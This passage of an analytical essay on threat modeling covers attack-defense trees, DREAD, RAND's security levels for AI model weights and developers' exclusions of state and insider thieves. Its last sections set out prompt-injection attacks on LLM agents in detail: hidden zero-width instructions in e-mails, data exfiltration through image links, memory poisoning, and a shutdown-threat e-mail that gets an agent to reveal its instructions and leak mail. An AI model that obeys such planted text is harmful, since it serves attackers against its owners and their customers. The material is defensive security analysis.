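Schiele and Gadyatskaya therefore recruited 53 computer science students and 49 students from other fields with very little technical background. All participants did the same tasks with attack-defense trees and drew a tree for a scenario they chose themselves. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they did the tasks, how easy and useful they found the trees, or whether they intended to use them. The trees they drew were also similar in size and quality. The researchers concluded that a limited technical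 background is enough for people to find attack-defense trees acceptable.

This is good news for anyone who has to show a tree to a finance director, but it doesn't show that the tree leads to better decisions. A manager can understand a tree and still approve the wrong countermeasure because the cheapest attack is missing. The students who found STRIDE easy missed most of the threats, so people's opinions of a method are a poor guide to its results. Schiele and Gadyatskaya's trees also had no leaf values, so nobody had to compare an attack with a budget. A test of pruning would give two groups the same system and the same money to spend, let only one group use a tree, and count how many attacks on a hidden list each group's choices would stop.

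### Cash machines and a warehouse

Fraile, Ford and colleagues, in *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, tried the method on a cash machine in a gas station. Two team members from industry and two from universities took six days to build the tree, and their expert on financial crime spent another ten days collecting documents and data. One branch, in which thieves connect their own device to the machine's electronics, contained 900 attacks. Listing the attacks exposed mistakes, such as an AND node at the top of an early version, which implied that thieves would use explosives and malicious software at the same time.

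The financial-crime expert estimated a likelihood for every leaf, and his colleagues checked the estimates. For card skimming, in which thieves fit a device that copies cards, he put the chance of installing the device at 0.85 and of cloning a card at 1. Two countermeasures were in place, chip cards (valued at 0.2) and contactless use (0.6). Together they stop 1 − (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.68 of the attacks, so skimming has a likelihood of 0.85 × 1 × 0.32 = 0.272. An estimate based on past data and industry surveys was about 0.3.

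The team took this close match as a sign that both the tree and the values were sound. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because quite different leaf values give the same result. The second column here is invented:

| | Expert's values | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves install the device | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| They clone a card | 1 | 1 |
| Countermeasures stop them | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Likelihood of skimming | 0.272 | 0.272 |
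| Likelihood without countermeasures | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Removing the countermeasures would triple the likelihood of skimming if the expert is right, but would raise it by only about half under the other values. The bank can't tell from the historical figure which is true. Fraile and colleagues also revised the tree or its values whenever a calculated figure was far from the recorded one, so some agreement was inevitable.

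The exercise shows which values practitioners can supply. Fraile and colleagues often found data for whole categories of crime, such as skimming, but none for the individual steps, which are the leaves where the standard calculation starts. Businesses and governments are also reluctant to publish details of attacks, because these could embarrass them and help other attackers. Even when a likelihood is available, it is of limited use for pruning because it averages over every thief who might try, whereas the defender needs to know what the attack would demand of a particular thief.

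The team's long discussions were about countermeasures that limit the damage without preventing the attack. For example, a customer blocks a card only after a thief has stolen it, and the team never found a satisfactory place in the tree for blocking. Because one expert supplied all the likelihoods, the exercise doesn't show how much several experts' independent estimates would have differed.

In *Attribute Decoration of Attack–Defense Trees* (2012), Bagnato, Kordy and colleagues built a tree for a warehouse that tracks its goods with radio tags, and tried a much wider range of values, including probability, impact and penalty. They note that such values typically come from people's estimates and from records of past events. The available records vary greatly from step to step. *RFID DoS warehouse*, a tree by the Luxembourg research group SaToSS showing ways to disrupt such a system, includes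 jamming the radio signal, blackmail and infiltrating the management. An analyst can look up the price of a jammer, but a warehouse is unlikely to have records of how often its management is infiltrated.

### Filling in the missing values

Two members of the cash-machine team later helped develop a method that can use data from anywhere in the tree. Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute evaluation on attack trees with incomplete information*, treat every unknown value as a variable and have a computer search for consistent values. These values must satisfy the rules for AND and OR nodes exactly, but they can depart from recorded figures and expert opinions, such as "skimming is more common than stealing the card", if those conflict.

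They tried it on cash-machine fraud in Lisbon, with figures they described as illustrative. They had data for five nodes and eight expert opinions. One opinion was that trapping a customer's card in the machine and trapping the cash were equally likely, but the recorded figures were 0.0094 and 0.0150. One program resolved the conflict by ignoring the 0.0150. Another changed both figures, to 0.0113 and 0.0131.

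The values it filled in for steps without data depended heavily on the program and on what the analyst told it:

| Step | Data only | Data and opinions, first program | Data and opinions, second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the card | 0.5 | 0.0078 | 0.0059 |
| Watch the customer enter the PIN | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Trick the card's owner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Any cash-machine fraud | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 |

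All three columns satisfy the tree's arithmetic and give the same overall likelihood of fraud, but stealing the card is about 85 times as likely in the first as in the third. The repeated 0.5 looks like a placeholder for a value that the data barely restrict.

The last row contains a problem that the programs did not detect. Lisbon had 300 machines and 83 frauds over six years, which is 0.0461 frauds per machine per year. Buldas and colleagues give this figure in their text, but their table and tree use 0.0046, a tenth of it. Skimming alone has a recorded figure of 0.0172, nearly four times the supposed total for all fraud. The programs still found a set of values that was consistent but wrong, because they could make up the difference by lowering the chance that thieves gain access to the machine.

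Buldas and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish how accurate the data are, and that the figures a program reports as conflicting may not include the wrong one. They argue that any consistent set of values is better than none, since the analyst can use it to explore what would happen if something changed. That is reasonable for exploring a tree but risky for pruning it, because a made-up number on the tree looks just like a measured one. It would be safer to have the program compute the lowest attack cost consistent with everything known, and to prune the attack only if even that cost exceeds the adversary's budget.

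### Why Microsoft gave up DREAD

Microsoft once tried to avoid detailed estimates by giving each threat a quick score called DREAD, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. An analyst rated the threat on each of the five, commonly from 1 to 10, and took the average.

| | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
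|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Threat B | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

In this invented example, threat A is a disaster that only a very capable attacker could cause, and threat B is a nuisance that almost anyone could cause. Both score 5 because DREAD averages the harm an attack does with how easy it is to carry out. A defender worried about amateurs should set A aside, and one worried about a foreign intelligence service should start with it, but neither can tell that from the score.

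Microsoft had stopped using DREAD by about 2008, mainly because the ratings were inconsistent. People scored the same threat differently, and the scale gave them no good way to settle arguments over whether it deserved a 6 or a 7. Discoverability caused particular trouble because developers could lower a threat's score by assuming that nobody would notice the flaw. The attack-potential score for smart cards leaves out harm, so unlike DREAD it doesn't mix harm with the difficulty of the attack.

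### Starting from the software

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modeling in Microsoft's secure-development program, objected to starting from a list of imagined attackers. In his 2014 book *Threat Modeling*, he advised teams to start from the software they are building instead. Most engineers have never met an attacker, so they imagine one with their own motives and habits. Shostack compared telling them to think like an attacker, which assumes knowledge they don't have, to telling a keen home cook to think like a professional chef.

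Knowing the attacker also helps little in finding threats. An engineer who learns that a criminal has $50,000 and a tolerance for risk still doesn't know which part of the program to examine. And once a team has a particular person in mind, someone can dismiss an awkward threat by saying that nobody would ever do that, which prunes the threat without a leaf value or a written reason.

Shostack's argument is good advice about where to begin, but a much weaker case against adversary profiles, because a defender has to rank the threats. The first ten student teams drew diagrams with only about 14 parts on average, yet applying STRIDE in full would have produced an average of 214 threats per team. A team that can fix 20 of them has to choose which, and even if it never discusses attackers, it will choose based on some belief about who might attack.

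There is evidence that analysts do this anyway. Van Landuyt and Joosen studied the assumptions that students wrote down during STRIDE analyses and, as Tuma and Mbaka report, found that most were used to justify or eliminate a threat. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommended adding explicit models of the attacker. It is sensible to list threats by going through the software first, and only then compare them with an adversary profile. That way, an engineer's ignorance of criminals can't shorten the list, though it can still lead to mistakes about which threats to rule out.

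### Attackers who avoid work

Evidence about real attackers could replace some of this guesswork. A working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a particular flaw, costs a lot to develop and very little to reuse. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022), Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams therefore predicted that mass attackers would usually exploit only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to move on to new ones. Their records of attacks on large numbers of computers, covering about two million attack signatures, supported all three predictions.

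In a hypothetical example, an attacker can reach 100,000 computers and earns $1 from each one he breaks into. His old exploit still works on the 60 percent whose owners haven't installed the fix, so it earns him $60,000 at almost no cost. A new exploit would work on 90 percent but cost $50,000 to develop, leaving him $40,000. He earns more by keeping the old exploit until the share of computers vulnerable to it falls below 40 percent.

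This supports pruning costly attacks when the adversaries are criminals who will take whatever computers they can get. Most of them will never carry out the difficult attacks on the tree, even if they could afford to. It gives little support for pruning when the adversary is a spy who wants one particular computer. If its owner has installed the fix, the old exploit is useless to the spy, even if it still works on many other machines.

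The records also miss some attacks, since security software is much better at recognizing attacks that someone has already analyzed. A new exploit used quietly against a few targets may leave no signature, so the data somewhat overstate attackers' preference for old exploits. The thieves who bought a device for stealing Toyotas also avoided the work of developing one, so a high development cost alone is no reason to prune an attack.

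### What observation can't settle

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research raised a more general difficulty in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). A successful attack proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, so nobody can refute the claim that a countermeasure is necessary. If a bicycle owner goes without a recommended lock and still has the bicycle ten years later, whoever recommended the lock can reply that the right thief hasn't come along yet. New attacks give defenders reasons to add countermeasures, but no observation gives them a reason to remove one, so the list keeps growing.

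Pruning is one of the few ways to shorten the list of threats, and it relies on claims that can turn out to be wrong. The Toyota thefts, for example, refuted the claim that ordinary thieves can't send false messages on a car's network. But many years without such a theft would not have proved the claim, because thieves might have preferred other cars.

Herley's argument applies to what anyone can prove about a single system. Researchers could still compare breach rates across many systems, which would be the most direct test of whether threat modeling works. None of the STRIDE and attack-tree studies described here does this. They measure the threats people found, the time they took, how well they understood the diagrams and what they thought of them. Scandariato and colleagues noted that Microsoft had never published any figures on STRIDE's effectiveness. Bernsmed and Jaatun interviewed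 practitioners at four organizations, who agreed that analyzing threats makes a product more secure, but they were giving an opinion of their own work.

Such a comparison would need a large sample. Suppose 10 percent of organizations suffer a serious breach each year and the method reduces that to 7 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would have to follow, for a year, about 1,350 organizations that use the method and as many that don't. They would also have to assign the method at random, because companies that choose to draw attack trees are probably more careful about security in other ways.

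## AI model weights: choosing which thieves to defend against

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. The file that stores them can be terabytes in size, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. For a company that builds the most capable models, this file may be the thing most worth stealing, and the company must decide which thieves it can realistically keep out.

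In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) explained that a thief would avoid almost the whole expense of training a model and escape the developer's controls. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, but running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A company can refuse to help a customer build a weapon and can close his account, but it can't monitor or take back a copy on someone else's machines.

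### Five classes of attacker

RAND in effect wrote five adversary profiles, based on what an attacker can put into a single operation. The figures in its definitions are rough upper limits.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking tools |
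| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million | Legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | Expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

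Insiders fit the scale badly. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but he already has access. RAND put the two in the same category because defending against either takes a similar investment.

RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. They resemble the leaves of an attack tree, since a vector counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if reaching them requires other vectors. RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that one operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success against an average technology company with basic security, and each further point raises that limit by 20 percentage points.

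Two vectors show how the scores separate attackers. In social engineering, the attacker tricks an employee into giving him access. In candidate placement, he gets his own agent hired.

| Vector | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Candidate placement | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

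RAND treated an attack vector as feasible for a class of attacker if it scored above 1 for that class. By this test, even a company defending only against amateurs has to deal with social engineering. A company defending against the first three classes can prune candidate placement, but one also defending against state agencies has to consider that a new employee may be working for such an agency.

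Of the 38 vectors, the test leaves 10 for amateurs, 15 for opportunistic professionals, 29 for crime syndicates and insiders, 37 for standard state operations and all 38 for top-priority ones. Nine are feasible only for states, although RAND puts the number at eight in its text. The largest increase is from opportunistic professionals to crime syndicates and insiders, where the list nearly doubles. States have some methods of their own, but much of their advantage comes from being better at methods criminals already use.

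An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. If ten criminal groups each had an independent 10 percent chance of placing an agent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 65 percent. The scores also don't measure the chance of losing the weights, because RAND did not record which vectors an attacker needs together and which are alternatives, as an attack tree would with AND and OR nodes.

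Each score also combines the attacker's ability with willingness to accept the cost and risk. A crime syndicate scores 1 for an armed break-in, but it may well be able to find ten armed men and just be unwilling to use them. Unwillingness is a less reliable reason than inability to prune the attack.

### How sure the experts were

The scores are expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies, government specialists and experts on insider threats. It showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores reflect RAND's sense of where opinion centered. RAND disregarded opinions that conflicted with the record, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

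The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about espionage, physical break-ins, supply chains and the abilities of states, so a company deciding whether to exclude states must rely on the least certain scores. Opinions on model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from the model's answers to many questions, ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The published scores, which are 1 for the first three classes, 2 for the fourth and 3 for the fifth, do not show this disagreement.

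RAND warned that the scores might be too low, because experts can't score methods they have never heard of. Many of the experts with national security experience said most of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public.

RAND also warned against judging states by the full cost of an attack, since they can reuse tools they already have. An analyst who assigns $500,000 to a leaf for taking over computers through Chrome may wrongly rule out an agency that bought or developed the tool for this years ago.

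### From attackers to security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attackers in the class with the same number. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level at which the attack it blocks becomes feasible.

| Level | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
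| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft because model weights are large files. If hardware lets only 100 kilobytes per second leave the storage system, copying one terabyte takes almost four months. That gives the defender time to notice, though a class 5 attacker can wait for years. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits: some considered them extremely useful, with little loss of productivity, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

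The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. RAND concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

### Anthropic's exclusions in 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Its ASL-2 security standard covered opportunistic thieves, and ASL-3 was meant for sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It did so as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model required the standard.

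The attackers covered by Anthropic's policy included political hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, as well as state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excluded state programs that targeted Anthropic with novel attacks. It also excluded insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it.

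Anthropic widened the insider exclusion on May 14, 2025, eight days before it announced that ASL-3 was in force. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

The policy's reason for leaving out the strongest attackers was that the model should add little to their ability to do harm. This makes some sense for weapons, since a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is much less useful to a government that already employs weapons scientists. Unlike the burglar without a cutting torch, the strongest attackers might well be able to carry out the theft, but Anthropic expected it to do less damage.

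That reasoning doesn't work as well for insiders. An employee who sells a copy of the weights to a criminal group gives them to the people ASL-3 is supposed to stop. RAND counted a senior member of the research team as a class 3 attacker, so ASL-3 was a weaker commitment than SL3 in this respect, despite the similar name.

Other developers have described the attackers they plan for. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, recommended RAND's SL2 for models that could substantially help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI aimed for security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state thief, which leaves out states.

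### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft, if a model passed a capability threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research organization, Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

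The rewritten policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that some of the old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind less careful ones. RAND's conclusion that SL5 was out of reach was meant to show companies how much work remained, but Anthropic cited it as a reason not to promise that work on its own.

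In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed one part of the change. He reported that ASL-3 protections still apply and that security must now cover insiders. For the industry as a whole, the policy recommends protection even against a company's chief executive and refers to RAND's SL4. But Mowshowitz objected to the gap between these recommendations and Anthropic's own measures. He argued that if safety requires the industry-wide measures, a company that does less is presumably not safe enough.

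The division remains in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), which has a separate section of recommendations for the industry. State attackers are now part of the discussion, but an industry-wide recommendation doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop them.

### Are states the likeliest thieves?

Critics say these exclusions leave out the attackers with the best reasons to steal weights, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a state would otherwise spend $78 million to train a comparable model and can attempt the theft for $10 million, the limit for a class 4 operation. The expected penalty is close to zero, as with election interference, so the theft is worth trying if its chance of success is above 13 percent. For a model that costs $200 million to train, the break-even chance is 5 percent.

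Few criminals can make the same saving, because few would train such a model or own the computers to run it on a large scale. They could still sell the weights or hold them for ransom. A state could also pass stolen weights to an ally or lose them to another thief, so weights stolen by an attacker with little use for them can reach one who gains much more.

States also have the capacity for such thefts. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers can each carry out class 4 operations more than 100 times a year. So few companies build the most capable models that none of them can expect to escape notice.

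The best argument for the exclusions is that a company can finish the defense it has promised. If it promises to stop every state and can't, outsiders can't learn from the promise what it has achieved. Most of the work against criminals also makes a state's job harder, since 29 of the 38 vectors are feasible for both. Operation Aurora, which Google disclosed in 2010 and traced to China, compromised trade secrets at Google and other companies. It began with targeted phishing, a form of social engineering that even amateurs can use. The National Research Council had likewise advised organizations to deal with ordinary hackers first.

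This is a good argument for doing the cheaper work first, but it does not show that the weights are safe from states. A company that decides not to defend against states should assume that one may obtain a copy. The Council's other advice, to prepare to recover from a high-grade attack, is of little help because nobody can recall stolen weights. The company therefore has to consider the risk of theft before it trains a dangerous model.

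### Leaks by people with permission

The publicly known leaks of model weights support the critics of excluding insiders more than the critics of excluding states. RAND cited two leaks. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first Llama model, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of a Mistral model.

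Nobody needed to break in to get the weights in either case, so the thief's budget and hacking skill hardly mattered. Mistral and Meta had both shared the files with outsiders, and neither leaker was an employee of theirs guarding a secret model. The cases are therefore more direct evidence about the risk of trusting partners than about the risk of trusting staff. They provide no evidence about state theft either way, because a spy who succeeds has no reason to publish the weights.

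### Secrets that fit in a researcher's head

Even if a company reached SL5, a determined state could still try to steal its methods and train a model itself. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five classes to this problem and identifies 44 attack vectors against the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Unlike weights, this knowledge can leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a glimpse of a screen, and limits on outgoing data don't stop a researcher from remembering an idea.

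The experts they consulted rated the human routes as highly feasible for all five classes, including amateurs. Protection at the top two levels could require shielded and isolated offices, government-style vetting and travel restrictions for AI researchers. As with SL5 for weights, some of these measures might be impossible without government help. The researchers expected security to conflict with productivity more than it does for weights, because the restrictions would affect people's daily work as well as a set of servers.

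Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state two years behind could cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $12.5 million by stealing the missing methods. The researchers suggest that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods at only the second if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That could work against a criminal group with no data center, but a state that can train its own models might take the methods instead.

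## Attack trees for applications built on language models

A company can keep its model weights on an isolated network, but an application built on a language model has to read what strangers send it. An assistant that answers customers' e-mail must open all of it, including an attacker's. The attacker doesn't need the weights if he can get the model to follow his instructions instead of its owner's.

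### Instructions in the mail

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a language model will read. An attacker can type them to the model directly or, in indirect injection, hide them in an e-mail, web page or document that the model later reads. The attack works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, as Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues explain in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025). They regard this as an insecure feature more than a bug, since following plain-language instructions also makes the models useful. Among the 34 models they compared, those with stronger reasoning resisted attacks better, but larger models were no more secure than smaller ones.

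If a model can only write answers, a successful injection may do little harm. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can also search a mailbox, query a database or send messages. An attack on an agent is an AND node because the attacker needs both a model that follows the injected instructions and a tool that does something he wants. The two steps can be far apart in time. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine web search and influences its behavior weeks later in an unrelated task. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested for such delayed attacks.

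### Fitting STRIDE to machine learning

Analysts looking for leaves have tried keeping STRIDE's six categories but giving them new meanings. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's safety rules. According to *AegisShield* (2025), Mauri and Damiani had already adapted STRIDE to machine learning under the same name in 2022. *SecMLOps* (2026) applies the original six categories to each part of a machine-learning system.

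Most threats specific to machine learning fit a STRIDE category. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists eight. Corrupting a model is tampering, and overloading it is denial of service. Copying the model through its answers, or finding out whether someone's record was in the training data, is information disclosure. Evasion is the hardest to place. In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that the model gets wrong, such as a malicious file that a virus detector passes as harmless. The attacker doesn't alter the detector or its data and gains no privileges. An analyst could call this spoofing, but might not think of evasion when reading the usual definition of spoofing, so evasion is the strongest candidate for a separate category.

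Prompt injection has the opposite problem of belonging under at least three headings, because the e-mail poses as the owner's instruction, changes what the agent does and lets an outsider use the owner's privileges. The analyst has to use an attack tree to work out which tool the attacker needs next, because none of the headings shows this.

### A booking platform and its assistant

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) builds attack trees for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In its scenario, a developer who runs a small online booking platform gives the assistant access to customer e-mail, the production database and a command line. He talks to it through Telegram, a messaging app.

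The developer first rates how bad it would be if someone read, altered or disabled each asset. This step produced nine harmful outcomes, eight of them rated High. The analyst then drops any adversary who has no credible motive or no way to reach the system. Each remaining outcome becomes the goal of a tree with three levels below it: objectives, techniques for achieving them, and the specific places where each technique could work.

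One goal is to steal other customers' personal details, and the adversary is a malicious customer with little technical skill. He has two objectives and needs both:

- He has to redirect the assistant. He sends a support e-mail with an attachment containing invisible instructions, for example in characters of zero width.
- He has to get the data out. The assistant can upload it with a command, e-mail it, or include in a Telegram reply an image whose web address contains the data. Telegram fetches such images automatically and so delivers the data to the attacker's server.

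Each leaf carries two ratings, both from expert judgment. The first compares the attacker's skill with the skill the step takes, and the second estimates how likely the step is to succeed against existing countermeasures. A table combines them into a likelihood:

| | Success unlikely | Success moderately likely | Success likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker falls well short of the skill | Low | Low | Moderate |
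| Attacker falls somewhat short | Low | Moderate | High |
| Attacker has the skill | Moderate | High | High |

The top row shows that lack of skill alone never rules an attack out. If nothing blocks a step, it rates Moderate even for an attacker with much less skill than it requires. This precaution is sensible when someone else may publish the text of a working e-mail, as happened with the device for stealing Toyotas. In this method, the analyst prunes earlier, by dropping adversaries who lack motive or access.

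An objective is as likely as its easiest step, and the goal is as likely as the less likely of its two objectives. Low, Moderate and High count as 1, 2 and 3, and the risk is the likelihood multiplied by the harm, which is 3 here.

| Countermeasures | Redirecting the assistant | Getting the data out | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | 9 |
| Sandbox without network access | High | High | 9 |
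| Sandbox, approved e-mail recipients, cleaned-up replies | High | Low | 3 |

The sandbox runs the assistant's commands in a sealed environment, so it stops the upload. But the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, and the attacker can still use e-mail or the image. The risk falls only when the developer restricts whom the assistant may write to and removes suspicious web addresses from its replies. The rating for redirecting the assistant stays High throughout, because the assistant has to read customers' e-mail. Blocking either objective is enough to stop the attack. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that limiting what an agent can do works better than trying to recognize every malicious instruction.

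The final score of 3 depends on the attacker's skill. Under the combination table, a step that will probably fail has a Low likelihood only if the attacker lacks some of the skill it requires. If the attacker had all of that skill, the same countermeasures would leave the likelihood at Moderate and the risk at 6.

Each goal also needs its own countermeasures. A competitor could hide an instruction in a web page that makes the assistant pair every booking in the database with every other. With 10,000 bookings, that query produces 100 million rows and can bring the platform down. The sandbox doesn't help either, because the assistant needs the database to do its work. Limits on queries do help, lowering the risk from 9 to 3.

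Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that considering only the easiest step can understate the danger when several steps are about equally promising. If an attacker tries three independent ways of getting the data out, each with a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 66 percent. The researchers therefore recommend also counting the open routes.

### A hospital assistant scored like ordinary software

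Expert ratings on a three-grade scale are easy to dispute. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, took their values from published software flaws instead. They drew attack-defense trees for a medical assistant with three attacker goals: interfering with treatment, leaking health records and making the records unavailable. For each leaf they found a similar known flaw and reused part of its score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the car industry also allows. The borrowed part multiplies four factors:

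exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

A flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, without special conditions, an account or a victim's click, gets the maximum score of 3.89. The scores move up the tree by the same rule as in the booking platform's trees.

In the tree for interfering with treatment, prompt injection has two stages. The attacker first gains control of what reaches the model, for example by hijacking a clinician's computer (3.89) or stealing an access key (2.07), and then injects his instructions. The researchers calculated what different countermeasures would achieve:

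| Countermeasures | Reaching the model | Injecting instructions | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Guards on the model's input | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Stronger logins, computers and connections | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Both, plus human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Nagaraja and Bahsi give human approval the highest of their four cost levels, which measure the defender's effort, but it doesn't improve on the third row. They see this as a strength of the method, because a hospital can avoid duplicating effort for the same protection.

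The third row looks better than it should because the tree makes control of the prompt channel a necessary first stage even for indirect injection. Someone who plants instructions in an outside medical database that the assistant consults doesn't need a clinician's login, just as the malicious customer needed only an e-mail address. Stronger logins would leave the database attack about as easy as before.

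The other reason is the rule that the injection stage counts as complex if at least half of the ways to complete the first stage are complex. Suppose a tree lists one easy way in, and the whole attack scores 3.89. If the analyst adds two difficult ways in, most are now difficult and the score drops to 2.22, although the easy way is still open. Giving the attacker more options should never make an attack look harder. An analyst who used this rule with a cutoff could prune an attack only because they had listed more ways to carry it out.

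Without countermeasures, the attacks' scores differ little. Once harm is included, many branches for all three goals score near 7.5 out of 10, because most involve an easy attack over a network and a single severe kind of harm. The researchers say equal scores don't mean equal risks and recommend using the scores mainly to compare countermeasures.

### Attack graphs that a program draws

Both teams drew their trees by hand. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) uses a program instead, for applications in which several agents pass work to one another. The analyst lists facts about the application, such as which agent reads the user's request, which model it uses and whether anything filters its input. The program then applies general rules to these facts. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it receives input, runs on a model with a recorded weakness and has no input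 filter. Under another, the attack passes to the next agent. The program repeats this until nothing new follows, then draws the result as an attack graph, in which several attacks can share a step.

The researchers tried it on a trip planner and an e-mail responder, both running on GPT-4o-mini. In the trip planner, an instruction in the travel request sends the research agent to a malicious blog with invisible text, and the itinerary directs the traveler to a dangerous place. In the e-mail responder, an attacker e-mails a threat to shut the agent down unless it reveals its instructions. The attacker then uses those instructions to write a second e-mail, which gets the agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with extracts.

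For each step, the program looks up in a database how often published attacks succeeded against the model. The database had 44 entries, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. One entry, for an attack that plants a malicious file among a model's reference documents, gives a success rate of 64 percent. The program ranks agents by multiplying the success rate by the agent's number of connections, on the assumption that a well-connected agent can do more damage. It ranks whole attacks by multiplying the values along the path, so longer attacks tend to score lower. That may be wrong for the e-mail responder, where the first message made the second more likely to work.

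The graphs contained every attack the team had carried out, but the team had also written rules for those attacks. This shows that the program can represent them, but it is little evidence of whether the program would find an attack nobody had thought of.

| | Attacker's cost or skill | Source of the values | Ranking tested against real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van hamme and colleagues | Skill in three grades, no money | Expert judgment | Not reported |
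| Nagaraja and Bahsi | Access, complexity, privileges and a victim's help, no money | Scores of similar software flaws | Not reported |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Neither | Published success rates and counts of connections | No, only the team's own attacks reproduced |

A defender could not use any of the three to work out which attacks cost more than a given adversary can spend. For prompt injection, this is partly because an attempt costs so little. The low cost also means that an attack with a low chance of success can still be a realistic threat, because the adversary can afford to repeat it.

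### Two percent, a hundred times

A low success rate per attempt does not by itself justify pruning an attack that the attacker can afford to repeat. Suppose an injected e-mail works 2 percent of the time, attempts are independent, and each e-mail costs one cent. An attacker who spends a dollar on 100 e-mails succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Thirty-five e-mails give him about an even chance.

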